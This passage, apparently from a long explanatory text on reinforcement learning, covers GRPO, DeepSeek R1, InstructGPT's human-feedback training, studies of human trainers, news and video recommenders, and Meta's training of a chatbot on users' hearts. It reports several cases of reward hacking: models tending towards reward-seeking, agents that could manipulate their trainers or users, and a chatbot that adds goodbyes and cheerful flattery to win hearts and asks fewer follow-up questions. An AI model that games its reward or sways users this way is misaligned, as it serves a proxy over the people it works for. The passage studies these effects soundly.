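GRPO's arithmetic roughly shows how such a pressure works. Suppose a habit, such as double-checking, appears in a tenth of the attempts at a question, and attempts with the habit earn 0.2 more reward on average than those without it. Attempts with the habit then average 0.18 above the group's mean. Because they are a tenth of the group, the total push towards the habit is 0.018, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If the habit appeared in half of the attempts and helped just as much, the push would be 0.05.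 So a habit spreads faster if it is more useful, and if it is already fairly common.

The variety of tasks matters because a trick for one type of geometry problem is reinforced only on problems of that type, whereas working out what the grader checks can help on almost any task. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, led to the same hypothesis. In that model, even a very rare tendency to reason about reward could prevail if the tasks were varied enough.

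Developers can't simply avoid varied training, because it makes models more broadly useful. To apply the framework, someone also has to recognise the trait in the model's attempts, which is easy for a word like "wait" but difficult for a motive that usually produces the same behaviour as obedience.

### What a checker cannot judge

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. Training didn't discourage this, because a correct answer earned the same reward whatever mixture of languages the reasoning used. The model was also weak at writing and at open-ended questions, for which DeepSeek had no checker.

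For R1, DeepSeek supplemented the answer checker's reward with one for the share of words in the intended language. This made the reasoning easier to read but made the model slightly worse at solving problems.

A program can still count words in the right language. It is much harder to write one that detects a condescending tone or determines whether a student who pasted in a homework problem wanted the solution or a hint. Even in programming, tests cover only what their author thought of, and code that passes them may be too messy for anyone else to maintain.

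DeepSeek handled such questions with reward models, which learn to predict judgements of quality. It used them only in the last 400 of the 1,700 updates in R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking. To train the reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek had another of its language models compare pairs of answers, and kept 66,000 pairs. The questions came from public collections and from users who had agreed to share their data, but those users did not judge the answers.

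## A language model rewarded by the judgement of paid raters

OpenAI faced the problem of open-ended requests several years before DeepSeek did. Its language model GPT-3 had learned to continue text from the internet, not to follow instructions. When researchers asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more requests for stories. No program could grade such a story, so OpenAI paid people to judge answers and trained the model on their judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting model, InstructGPT. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released later that year, used much the same method.

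### A backflip from 900 comparisons

The method came from work on simulated robots and video games. A reward for a backflip is hard to write in terms of positions and speeds, but almost anyone can tell which of two attempts looks more like a backflip. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues used such comparisons to train a simulated one-legged robot. They watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour, the robot could do a backflip, land upright and repeat it.

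The researchers judged the backflips themselves. For most of their standard tasks, they hired contractors, who received a one- or two-sentence description of each task and took three to five seconds per comparison. On the standard robot tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched agents that learned from the real reward.

An agent may practise for thousands of hours, more than anyone can watch. Christiano and colleagues therefore trained a second network, the reward model, to predict rewards from a person's judgements. While the agent practises to earn those predicted rewards, the person compares clips of its practice, and the reward model adjusts to fit all the comparisons so far. The person judges less than 1% of what the agent does.

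Raters have to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers used only comparisons from the start of training, the agent later reached situations unlike any in those clips, where the reward model's predictions were poor. In the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but didn't try to score, so the rallies went on indefinitely.

### From comparisons to a score

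Christiano and colleagues found that people were more consistent when they compared two clips than when they scored one, but reinforcement learning needs a number. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952, gets from one to the other. It gives each answer a score, r, and assumes that:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

This is the softmax formula from the matchbox section, with two answers in place of two actions. If answer A has a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.4, the chance that a rater prefers A is 69%. Only the gap of 0.8 matters, so scores of 11.2 and 10.4 would give the same result. The difference between two chess players' ratings similarly predicts how often one will beat the other.

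Training changes the reward model's weights to make the raters' actual choices more probable. If a rater picks A, as the scores predicted, training slightly widens the gap between the scores. If the rater picks B, training narrows the gap, and the adjustment is about 2.2 times as strong (0.69 / 0.31) because the scores made that choice less probable. This part is supervised learning, since the rater's choice serves as the right answer.

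Disagreement between raters affects the two scores only by narrowing the gap between them. If 73 out of 100 raters would choose A, the best-fitting gap is about 1.0, and the scores don't record who the other 27 were or why they preferred B.

### InstructGPT in three stages

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. It selected them partly for how well they recognised sensitive content. Most spoke English and lived in the United States or Southeast Asia. The training then had three stages:

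1. Contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts (requests to the model), and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the models. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. OpenAI trained a reward model with six billion weights on these pairs.
3. The model from the first stage answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and PPO changed the weights to raise the scores.

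The prompts and the judgements came from different people:

| Stage | Prompts by contractors | Prompts by customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A good answer to each prompt |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

Contractors wrote most of the early prompts because OpenAI needed plain instructions to get started, and people rarely gave these to GPT-3. Other prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on the Playground, a test page on OpenAI's website, where OpenAI alerted them that their prompts might be used for training. OpenAI used at most about 200 prompts from each customer, filtered out personal details, and used no data from the products that customers had built on its models.

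So customers largely determined what the model practised on, but they had no say in which answers earned a reward. A contractor might rank an answer first even if it was useless to the customer, because the contractor had only the text of the prompt and had to guess what the customer wanted and where the answer would be used.

A customer's prompt also never changed the model that was answering it. OpenAI released the first version, which had learned only from demonstrations, in early 2021, and the prompts people sent to it helped train later models. A prompt could therefore affect the weights of a later release, and so the answers of everyone who used that release.

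### The penalty for drifting

A reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those it has seen people judge, as the endless games of Pong showed. Most of the answers that InstructGPT's contractors ranked came from models that had only imitated demonstrations. If reinforcement learning moved the model far from that starting point, it might find strange text that the reward model scored too highly. OpenAI therefore subtracted a penalty from the score:

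reward = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_start(y | x))

- r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x.
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training gives that answer, and π_start(y | x) is the probability that the model from the first stage gave it.
- β sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B from the example above, and both start at 50%. Without a penalty, training would push the probability of A towards 100%, because A always scores higher. With the penalty, the expected reward is highest when A is e^(0.8/β) times as likely as B. If β is 1, that ratio is 2.2, so the model gives A 69% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer it. If β is 0.1, the ratio is nearly 3,000 and the model almost never gives B. The strength of the penalty therefore affects how much the trained model reflects a minority's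 preferences, as well as how far it can move from its starting point.

InstructGPT's reference copy stayed fixed throughout training, unlike DeepSeek's. Despite the penalty, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, and a stronger penalty never fully restored the reading scores. Mixing in some of GPT-3's original training text worked better but didn't recover all the losses.

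### What the contractors taught it

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time on prompts from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training. Both models had 175 billion weights. The figure fell to 71% when OpenAI added a carefully chosen introduction to each prompt to help GPT-3 follow instructions. Contractors also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to those from the full GPT-3, although it was less than a hundredth of the size.

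Contractors both supplied the training signal and measured its success, which looks circular. OpenAI therefore hired a separate group who had supplied no training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original contractors. So the model had not learned only the quirks of its own raters. But OpenAI drew the new group from the same two firms, and it didn't ask the customers who had written the prompts which outputs they preferred.

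The contractors agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by contractors whose judgements they were trained on and 70% of choices by other contractors, so they were nearly as accurate as another contractor would have been. To save money, OpenAI usually had just one contractor judge each comparison.

OpenAI had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT answered that nobody could predict it accurately and listed several possibilities, including that the pumpkin would be knocked over. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction unintentionally led to such hedging. They also accept that the model reflects the preferences of the contractors, the researchers who instructed them and the customers who chose the prompts.

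### Is a person's feedback a reward like any other?

PPO uses the reward model's score just as it would use points in a game. Several studies of agents trained directly by a person watching them suggest that people don't give feedback the way a game gives points.

Knox and Stone (2009) argue in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* that a trainer's feedback already accounts for an action's long-term effects. Suppose a colleague presses a "good" button when the can robot heads for its charger, because charging will let it collect cans later. If the robot also adds up all the approval it expects in future, it counts those cans twice. Their system, TAMER, therefore predicts how much the trainer will approve of each possible action and takes the one with the highest prediction. It ignores later approval, which amounts to setting γ to zero.

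In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) had people train a simulated robot to reach a goal in a small maze, using one key for reward and another for punishment. About 87% of the trainers created a "positive circuit", a loop of moves that earned more reward than punishment. For example, a loop of four moves that earns three rewards and one punishment adds 2 to the total reward on each lap. The shortest route to the goal took 19 moves, so even if the trainer rewarded every one of them, ten laps of the loop would earn more. Reaching the goal also ended the round, so the robot could earn no more rewards. An agent that maximised its total reward would therefore avoid the goal, and agents that gave future rewards the most weight did worst at the maze.

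People also use rewards in ways that a standard algorithm will misinterpret. In a study published in full in 2008, Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal had 18 people teach a virtual cook to bake a cake by giving it rewards on a slider from −1 to 1. According to MIT Media Lab's *Sophie's Kitchen*, people often gave a reward to encourage what the cook seemed about to do, whereas a standard algorithm would credit the reward to what the cook had just done. The participants changed their approach as they learned how the cook behaved, and they gave more positive than negative feedback overall. All but one succeeded in teaching the task, though their strategies greatly affected how long it took.

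The most direct evidence comes from *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, in which MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones. After each step, people chose a response on a slider that ran from punishments, such as a mild electric shock, to praise and treats. The researchers recorded each response as a number from −50 to 50.

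In fact, they had scripted the dog's behaviour. In the last of three rounds, every dog avoided the green squares but took a longer route than necessary. Only the first two rounds differed:

| The dog's route in the first two rounds | Average response to the first step of the last round |
|---|---|
| Straight through the green squares | +9.8 |
| The same long, safe route | −18.3 |
| The shortest safe route | −10.8 |

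People rewarded the dog for a step if it had done worse before, and punished it for the same step from the same square if it hadn't. In noughts and crosses, by contrast, a row of three noughts is a win however well the machine played last time. The study used one simple task, and the researchers had told people in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", which may have made the effect stronger. The difference between the "alright" and "good" groups was not statistically reliable, but both clearly differed from the "bad" group.

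These responses resemble r − b in Williams's rule, the reward minus a baseline, because people judged a step against what the dog usually did. MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, that uses the person's feedback in the update in place of r − b. One of the researchers used it to teach a wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) proves that a variant of COACH converges when feedback follows this pattern exactly, which real trainers can only approximate.

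On the same robot, TAMER sometimes unlearned a behaviour because its trainer rewarded it. The trainer first gave many rapid rewards for standing still near a ball. When the trainer later gave a single reward for standing still, the robot started to move. TAMER had treated the smaller reward as a new, lower estimate of what standing still was worth, so it now predicted more reward for moving forward than for standing still.

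A defender of the usual view can reply that people are part of the environment. In Sutton and Barto's scheme, a trainer with a slider is part of the environment, as is the can-collecting robot's battery. Silver and Sutton point out that a dog learns entirely from experience, even though people are part of that experience. If a trainer's response depends on what the dog did earlier, the state can include the dog's history, so that the reward again follows a fixed rule.

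The reply is right by definition, but it doesn't settle whether an agent should maximise this reward. In the maze, maximising a well-defined reward kept the agent away from the goal. When Knox and Stone sent the robot back to the start after each success and let the rewards continue, agents that valued future rewards did well. The trainers were part of the environment in both versions, so nobody could have predicted from that fact which version would work.

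MacGlashan and colleagues say that feedback can be treated as an ordinary reward only if it stays the same over time and the person intends the agent to maximise it. Including the trainer's expectations in the state accounts for changing feedback in theory, but it also lets the agent manipulate those expectations. A dog, for example, could gain by misbehaving and then improving if the praise outweighed the punishment.

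Ranking answers side by side avoids part of the problem, because a contractor compares each answer with others to the same prompt and doesn't need to know how the model behaved last month. InstructGPT's reward model also stayed the same while PPO was using it, and no person took part in that stage. DeepMind's *Learning through human feedback* describes the 2017 method as a departure from classic reinforcement learning because the agent learns from a predictor rather than from rewards it collects in its environment. The contractor's intention is still a problem, because someone who ranks one answer above another means only that it is better, not that the model should find whatever text scores highest.

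### Judging before or after the consequences

Silver and Sutton have a different objection to raters, which their cake example illustrates. They call judging in advance "human prejudgement" and argue that it usually puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on what an agent can achieve. As an example of what is possible without raters, they give AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 human proofs and then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs. It later reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

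People can train a model to do something they don't know how to do themselves, as long as they can recognise a good attempt. Christiano and colleagues trained a one-legged robot to do a backflip this way. In Enduro, a driving game, their human-trained agent did better than a standard agent that learned from the game's own score, because contractors rewarded progress towards overtaking another car before the agent could do it. Raters become a limit when they can no longer tell which of two attempts is better, which may happen much sooner with a new drug or a long mathematical argument than with a backflip.

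In Silver and Sutton's alternative, a user sets a goal such as "improve my fitness", and a neural network turns measurements such as heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken into a reward. The agent learns from that reward, mostly without human help. From time to time the user reports how satisfied they are, and that feedback adjusts which measurements the network uses. A little human feedback could therefore guide a lot of learning, as it did with the backflip, but here the person would judge results.

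In *The Era of Experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes (2025) objects that this does not settle how to make such an agent want what people want. An agent rewarded for satisfying its user can improve the user's fitness, or it can sway the user's opinion, for instance by setting easy goals and praising every result. In the comments, Byrnes expects that companies can train flagrant lying and cheating out of models like o3, but worries about future systems that get nearly all of their behaviour from reinforcement learning. One commenter was less hopeful, expecting that patching problems as they appear would work "in all the cases we test and try, until it doesn't".

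The two levels provide some protection. A poor heart rate can reveal a problem even when the user is cheerful, and an unhappy user's feedback can correct a badly chosen measurement. But the user has to notice that something is wrong, and an agent that can talk to the user can influence what they notice. Silver and Sutton also give little weight to an advantage of prejudgement. A doctor who rejects a dangerous exercise plan in advance protects the patient from it, whereas an agent that learns from consequences needs somebody to try the plan first.

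### AI judges and scoring guides

People judged all the pairs in InstructGPT's rankings, at least roughly 200,000 of them. By 2025, developers had handed much of this judging to language models. Anthropic had published a version in 2022 in which a model compared answers using a list of written principles, and DeepSeek also used a language model's comparisons for R1.

An AI judge costs far less per comparison than a paid rater. It can also keep judging new answers as the model changes, something the Pong agent lacked. But it may favour long or confident answers, and training will then produce more of them. A reward model trained on people's choices has the same problem.

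A written scoring guide, or rubric, narrows the judge's task. For a request to draft a job application, an expert might give five points for inventing no experience, three for addressing the advertised job and two for staying under a page. A language model checks each item, and a letter that is accurate and relevant but too long gets 8 out of 10, or a reward of 0.8. In 2025, researchers at Scale AI used rubric scores as rewards for questions in medicine and science, with GRPO as the training algorithm. Language models also wrote those rubrics, using reference answers from experts.

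Rubrics suit questions that have no single right answer but have recognisable mistakes. They are less useful for deciding whether a joke is funny, where a direct comparison by a person may still be the best signal. In 2026, human raters, AI judges and automatic checkers are all in use, and a developer can combine them in one training run. People may now write the criteria or check the AI judge's work instead of ranking every answer. But a rubric is still a judgement made in advance, so the letter's score stays the same even if the applicant sends it and never hears back.

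## News and video feeds that learn from clicks

A website that recommends news or videos can learn what people like from whether they click on the items it shows, without paying raters to guess. This is implicit feedback, because visitors are choosing something to read or watch, not grading the system. Some recommenders use it to change what the next visitor sees, so the popular belief that AI products learn as people use them is truer of these recommenders than of most chatbots.

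### One choice, one reward

The simplest way to set up the problem is as a contextual bandit. "Bandit" comes from "one-armed bandit", a name for a slot machine, and "contextual" means that the system has information about the situation before it chooses. In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) describe a system that, in each round, receives information about the visitor and the available articles, picks one article, and then updates its rule for choosing based on whether the visitor clicked. A click earns a reward of 1, and no click earns 0.

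The round ends there, and nothing the visitor does next affects the reward. A click on a misleading headline that then drives the reader away therefore brings the same reward as a click on a good article. In the terms used for the can robot, γ is zero. Each reward belongs to a single choice, so there is no credit assignment problem, but the system still has to explore.

One way to explore is to give less-tried articles a bonus. A common version of the upper confidence bound rule scores each article as:

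score = mean + √(2 ln N / n)

The mean is the article's click rate so far, n is how many times the site has shown it, and N is the total number of showings for all articles. The site always shows the article with the highest score.

Suppose article A has 30 clicks in 1,000 showings and article B has 2 in 100. A's click rate is 0.03 and its bonus is 0.12, so it scores 0.15. B's click rate is only 0.02, but its bonus is 0.37, so it scores 0.39 and the site shows B. This is reasonable because an article that 4% of visitors would click could easily get only 2 clicks in its first 100 showings. Each further showing shrinks B's bonus. If B keeps getting clicks 2% of the time, the site shows it about 750 more times before A scores higher, and gets seven or eight fewer clicks than it would have by showing A instead.

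The idea dates from 1985, and *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that it is enough to balance trying options against using the best one found so far as well as possible. But this version of the bonus has to work for rewards anywhere between 0 and 1, so it is larger than it needs to be when click rates are a few percent. Li and colleagues therefore adjusted its size using a day of data. The system failed to find the good articles when the bonus was too small and showed bad ones too often when it was too large.

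### Yahoo's front page

In 2009, the most prominent spot on Yahoo's front page showed one article at a time, from a pool that human editors refreshed every hour. New articles had no record of clicks, and many visitors had no history either. Li and colleagues developed LinUCB, which adds facts about the visitor to the upper confidence bound rule.

They condensed more than 1,000 facts about each visitor, such as age group, location and past reading, into six numbers. Five measured how closely the visitor matched each of five groups with similar tastes, and the sixth was a constant. With x for this list, LinUCB scores article a as:

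score = x·θ_a + α √(xᵀ A_a⁻¹ x)

The first term predicts the click rate by multiplying each of the visitor's numbers by the article's weight for it and adding the results. The second term is the bonus, and α sets its size. The matrix A_a is a running record of the kinds of visitor who have seen the article.

In a simplified case, every visitor is either a cook or a sports fan, and the site has shown a cake recipe to 899 cooks and 24 sports fans. The record starts at 1 for each group, so the bonus is α/√900, or α/30, for a cook and α/√25, or α/5, for a sports fan. The site has less data on sports fans, so it gives much more weight to trying the recipe on another one.

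Li and colleagues tested this on past records rather than live visitors. The records came from May 2009 and covered a share of traffic for which Yahoo had picked the article at random. They went through the records in order and worked out which article each method would have shown. If it matched the one the visitor had seen, the record counted and the method could learn from it. Otherwise they skipped it. With 20 articles in the pool, about one record in 20 would count. Because the original choices were random, the matching records give a fair estimate of what would have happened live, provided that one visitor's behaviour doesn't affect another's. The test covered a week and about 36 million records.

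The researchers compared LinUCB with a simpler method that shows a random article some of the time and otherwise the one with the highest click rate. Both methods explored only on a small share of the traffic, called the learning share here, and all other visitors got the article that currently looked best. The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for choosing articles at random.

| Method | Facts about the visitor | Most visitors | Learning share |
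|---|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | No | 1.60 | 1.33 |
| Upper confidence bound | No | 1.59 | 1.57 |
| Random exploration | Yes | 1.77 | 1.31 |
| LinUCB | Yes | 1.80 | 1.65 |

Among most visitors, LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than random exploration that used no facts about the visitor. Adding those facts to random exploration raised clicks by 10.8% over the same baseline, so most of the gain came from using them. LinUCB's way of exploring mainly benefited the people in the learning share, who saw fewer bad articles. It also helped when data was scarce. With 1% of the data, a version of LinUCB that shares some weights between articles beat the simplest method by 20.1%.

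A click from a visitor in the learning share immediately changes a few dozen numbers, so the next visitor may see a different article. This is almost exactly what people imagine when they say a product learns from its users, but clicks from visitors outside the learning share have no effect on what the system learns.

### YouTube's old logs

YouTube has millions of videos, and one recommendation can affect what a person watches for the rest of the evening. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes how Google used REINFORCE, Williams's policy gradient rule, to train a neural network that recommends YouTube videos. The state is a summary of the user's history, and the policy gives each video a probability of being recommended. A recommended video that the user doesn't click gets a reward of zero. Unlike a bandit algorithm,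 this method also credits a recommendation with later rewards, added up over 4 to 10 hours.

The network learned from logs that YouTube collected every few hours, and it couldn't try out each small update on users before making the next. Many of the logged recommendations came from other systems. The data was therefore off-policy, and Chen and colleagues reweighted it with the standard correction. If the old systems showed a video with probability 0.2 and the new policy would show it with probability 0.4, a click on it counts double.

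A simulation with ten items worth 1 to 10 points showed why the correction is needed. The old policy showed the worst item 18% of the time and the best 2%. Without the correction, the new policy ended up showing each item with a probability proportional to its value times how often the old policy had shown it. It showed the best item 4.5% of the time, the same as the worst, and the two middle items about 14% each. With the correction, it learned to show the best item every time. On YouTube, the uncorrected version had a "rich get richer" effect, recommending videos because earlier systems had recommended them a lot.

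Chen and colleagues didn't control all the systems that had produced the logs, so they didn't have the old probabilities and trained a second part of the network to estimate them. They also capped the weights at about 20. Without the cap, a video whose probability rose from 0.001 to 0.1 would count 100 times, and one chance click could distort the training. When they raised the cap to about 148, viewing time fell by 0.52%.

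A further correction accounts for YouTube showing many videos at once. It multiplies each update by K(1 − π)^(K−1), where π is the video's probability in a single draw and K is the number of draws, set to 16. The multiplier is nearly 16 for a video that the policy hardly ever picks, 3.3 at a probability of 10%, and under 0.01 at 40%. A video with a 40% chance in each draw is almost certain to be on the page already, so training barely promotes it further, which leaves room for others.

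In live tests, the first correction nearly tripled the share of recommendations from outside the most recommended videos. People watched 0.53% more videos, with no measurable change in viewing time. The second correction raised viewing time by 0.85% and lowered the number of videos watched by 0.16%. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that these gains can't be added, because each improved system became the baseline for the next test. The network was only one of many that suggested videos, and a separate model ranked the suggestions before users saw them.

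During these tests, the network trained continuously on new events with a lag of less than 24 hours. All users shared the same weights, so one person's viewing could slightly affect another's recommendations the next day.

### Learning while serving

ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, shortened this delay to minutes for part of its model. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that trains on fresh behaviour while it serves recommendations. When a user clicks or likes something, a program creates a training example by pairing the action with the information the model had when it made the recommendation. One copy of the model trains on a stream of these examples and regularly sends its new weights to the copy that serves users.

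The whole model can take up several terabytes, too much to send every minute. Most of that is embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a user, a video or some other item. Only a small fraction of them change in any minute, so Monolith sends just those. ByteDance estimates that 100,000 changed embeddings take up about 400 megabytes. The rest of the network changes more slowly, and ByteDance updates it once a day, when traffic is lowest.

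Monolith's training is supervised because it learns to predict what users will do, with their actual behaviour as the right answer. The trial and error comes from the surrounding loop, in which its predictions affect what people see and their reactions become the next training examples.

Liu and colleagues measured the benefit of more frequent updates on a public set of advertising data. They trained a model on five days of clicks, then fed it the next two days of data in pieces. They measured AUC, the chance that the model scores a random clicked ad above a random unclicked one. It was about 79.4% without updates, 79.66% with updates every five hours, 79.78% every hour and 79.80% every half hour. Updating every five hours gave most of the gain, and going from every hour to every half hour added very little.

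In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training, about thirty times the relative gain in the simulation. Fresher weights helped in both cases, but the gains differ too much to estimate how much a typical feed would benefit.

Even Monolith doesn't learn from all user feedback. It leaves out items that appear only a handful of times, and it may train on only a sample of the recommendations people ignored. ByteDance also backs up the model only once a day. It calculated that, because of machine failures, a service with 15 million daily users would lose a day's feedback from 15,000 of them about every ten days, and it considered this acceptable.

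### Fixed weights and fresh histories

Someone who watches three videos about baking bread may find their feed full of bread videos a minute later, without any change to the model's weights. *USDB* (2026) describes how ByteDance looks up a user's history, which can contain tens of thousands of records, and gives it to the model in real time. The model's recommendations change with the history, much as a chatbot's replies change as a conversation gets longer.

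Many feeds, though not all, run on frozen weights with a live store of data. *The Misconception of Self-Learning Capabilities of Large Language Models During Production*, a blog post, argues that recommenders in general work this way and suggests that they are one reason people think chatbots learn during use. One exception is the early ranking stage of Instagram Reels, where the system described in *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cut the time for a video's updated embedding to reach the serving model from about five minutes to about 20 seconds. Meta has used the system since late 2025.

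Daily updates are still common. Companies typically refresh their recommenders periodically instead of after every event, according to *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). In the daily version the paper describes, the weights stay fixed until the next update while the facts about users stay current. One reason for waiting is that some rewards take time to arrive. If the target is how long a user will watch a streamer over the next three days, the total isn't known until the three days are over.

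Updating users' histories doesn't fully make up for old weights. In *X-split Argus*, Ploshkin, Stepanov and colleagues (2026) froze the weights of an advertising model but kept updating its users' histories. The model's advantage over the existing system shrank by about 0.05 percentage points a day. They now retrain the model daily, and a click takes one or two days to affect the weights, though it can affect that user's own recommendations much sooner.

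### Attention and approval

A click shows that something caught a person's attention, but not that they were glad to have seen it. Chen and colleagues took the rise in videos watched on YouTube as a sign that "users are indeed getting more enjoyment". But total viewing time hadn't measurably changed, so people may have been giving up on more videos partway through.

On Instagram Reels, likes and viewing time gave conflicting signals about the same videos. *CLEAR* (2026) compared recommendations that matched people's declared interests with other recommendations to the same group. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others, but they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were more likely to skip it within three seconds. A system that learned from likes would show more of the matching videos, while one that learned from viewing time might show fewer. The comparison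 wasn't an experiment, so the matching videos may have differed in other ways, such as length.

Clicks also depend on how a site presents an item. In an experiment with news articles, *A Unified Choice Model of News Selection* (2026) randomised each article's position and its displayed number of likes or shares. Those numbers predicted clicks better than the article's position or political stance did. Reweighting the logs can't remove this effect, because it corrects only for how often the old system showed an item, not for why people clicked.

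Sites could ask people what they expect to like. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026) found that a person's own guess about a particular film predicted their later rating better than all the machine signals combined. But people didn't answer most requests for a guess, whereas a site that relies on clicks gets some evidence from every visit.

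## Chatbots trained on users' hearts and thumbs

Many chatbots let users approve of a reply by pressing a button, such as a heart or a thumbs-up. These reactions are better evidence than clicks on a headline, because people have usually read the reply before they press the button. But few people press it, and those who do may be reacting to something other than the quality of the reply. Meta and OpenAI have described what happened when they trained chatbots on these reactions.

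### From a heart to a reward

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and choose a heart. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. They first checked which reactions correlated with users coming back. Among new users, a rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both send hearts and return.

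Users never see the answers that a model writes during training, so Meta needed a reward model to predict which ones they would give a heart, much as OpenAI had needed one to predict its contractors' rankings. The team collected a million replies from real conversations, each with up to ten preceding turns, and labeled those with a heart 1 and the rest 0. Only about one reply in 1,000 receives a heart, so the team raised the share of replies with hearts in the examples to 10%. It then trained a language model with eight billion weights to estimate the probability that a reply would receive a heart.

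A reply gets the same label, zero, whether the user was delighted but didn't send a heart, stopped reading halfway or was furious. The hearts clustered in chats where people bonded with the AI, asked for recommendations or wanted help with personal writing. Someone who asks for the boiling point of ethanol and gets the right answer probably closes the app without sending a heart. If satisfied users were equally likely to send one in every kind of conversation, giving these different reactions the same label would do little harm, because a reply that pleased twice as many people would still get twice as many hearts.

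The reward model therefore learned which replies prompt people to react. It was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals because people rarely respond to a refusal with a heart.

Another weakness of single hearts is that they may reflect the user's good mood as much as the reply. When a contractor instead ranks two answers to the same prompt, the prompt can't explain why one was preferred. To see how much this matters, Han and colleagues split up the pairs in a public set of raters' comparisons and labelled single answers as good or bad. The resulting reward model was only about 3% less accurate than one trained on whole pairs. But a rater had judged every answer in that set, so the test doesn't show what happens when most labels only record that a user didn't react.

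The heart model predicted changes in live hearts well. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with those changes. But none of those versions had been trained directly for hearts, and a score can stop predicting well once a model is trained to raise it.

### The live test

Meta then trained three versions of a chatbot with 70 billion parameters, which differed only in how much hearts counted. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, and both were scored by reward models trained on hired raters' comparisons. Predicted hearts had a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version. Each reward had its own set of prompts. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers and the matching reward model picked the best. Training then made that answer more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

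Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness scores below come from the reward model and are based on a fixed set of prompts.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | about 1,000 | 1.53 | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | about 1,100 | 1.46 | 2.0% |
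| Aggressive | 0.3 | about 1,280 | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% in the moderate version and by 28% in the aggressive one. The margin of error for the moderate version's increase is wide, from under 1% to almost 19%. Helpfulness fell by about 4% and 16%, respectively. On prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, the violation rate rose from 11.4% to just under 13% in both versions.

Replies changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where some users may well have wanted a warmer companion. Han and colleagues considered the moderate version a healthy balance and presented the method as a workable way to align chatbots with their users.

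### Why the model said goodbye

Users often send a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to receive one as the average message. The farewell came at the moment when happy users react, but it hadn't made them happy. The reward model couldn't separate correlation from cause, so it gave farewells high scores, and the chatbot got more reward by adding them.

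This is another case of the credit assignment problem. A user may give a heart because of several good replies, but only the last one is labeled as good. Michie, by contrast, added beads for every move in a game that MENACE won.

The habit became unhelpful. In one case, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting and wishing the user a wonderful day. When another user typed gibberish several times, the aggressive version said goodbye each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, since a question keeps the conversation open.

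Goodbyes explain little of the rise in hearts. If replies with "bye" kept earning twice the usual number of hearts, the increase in such replies would have raised total hearts by about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. The warmer tone probably contributed much more, but it is harder to decide whether the change in tone was reward hacking or an improvement.

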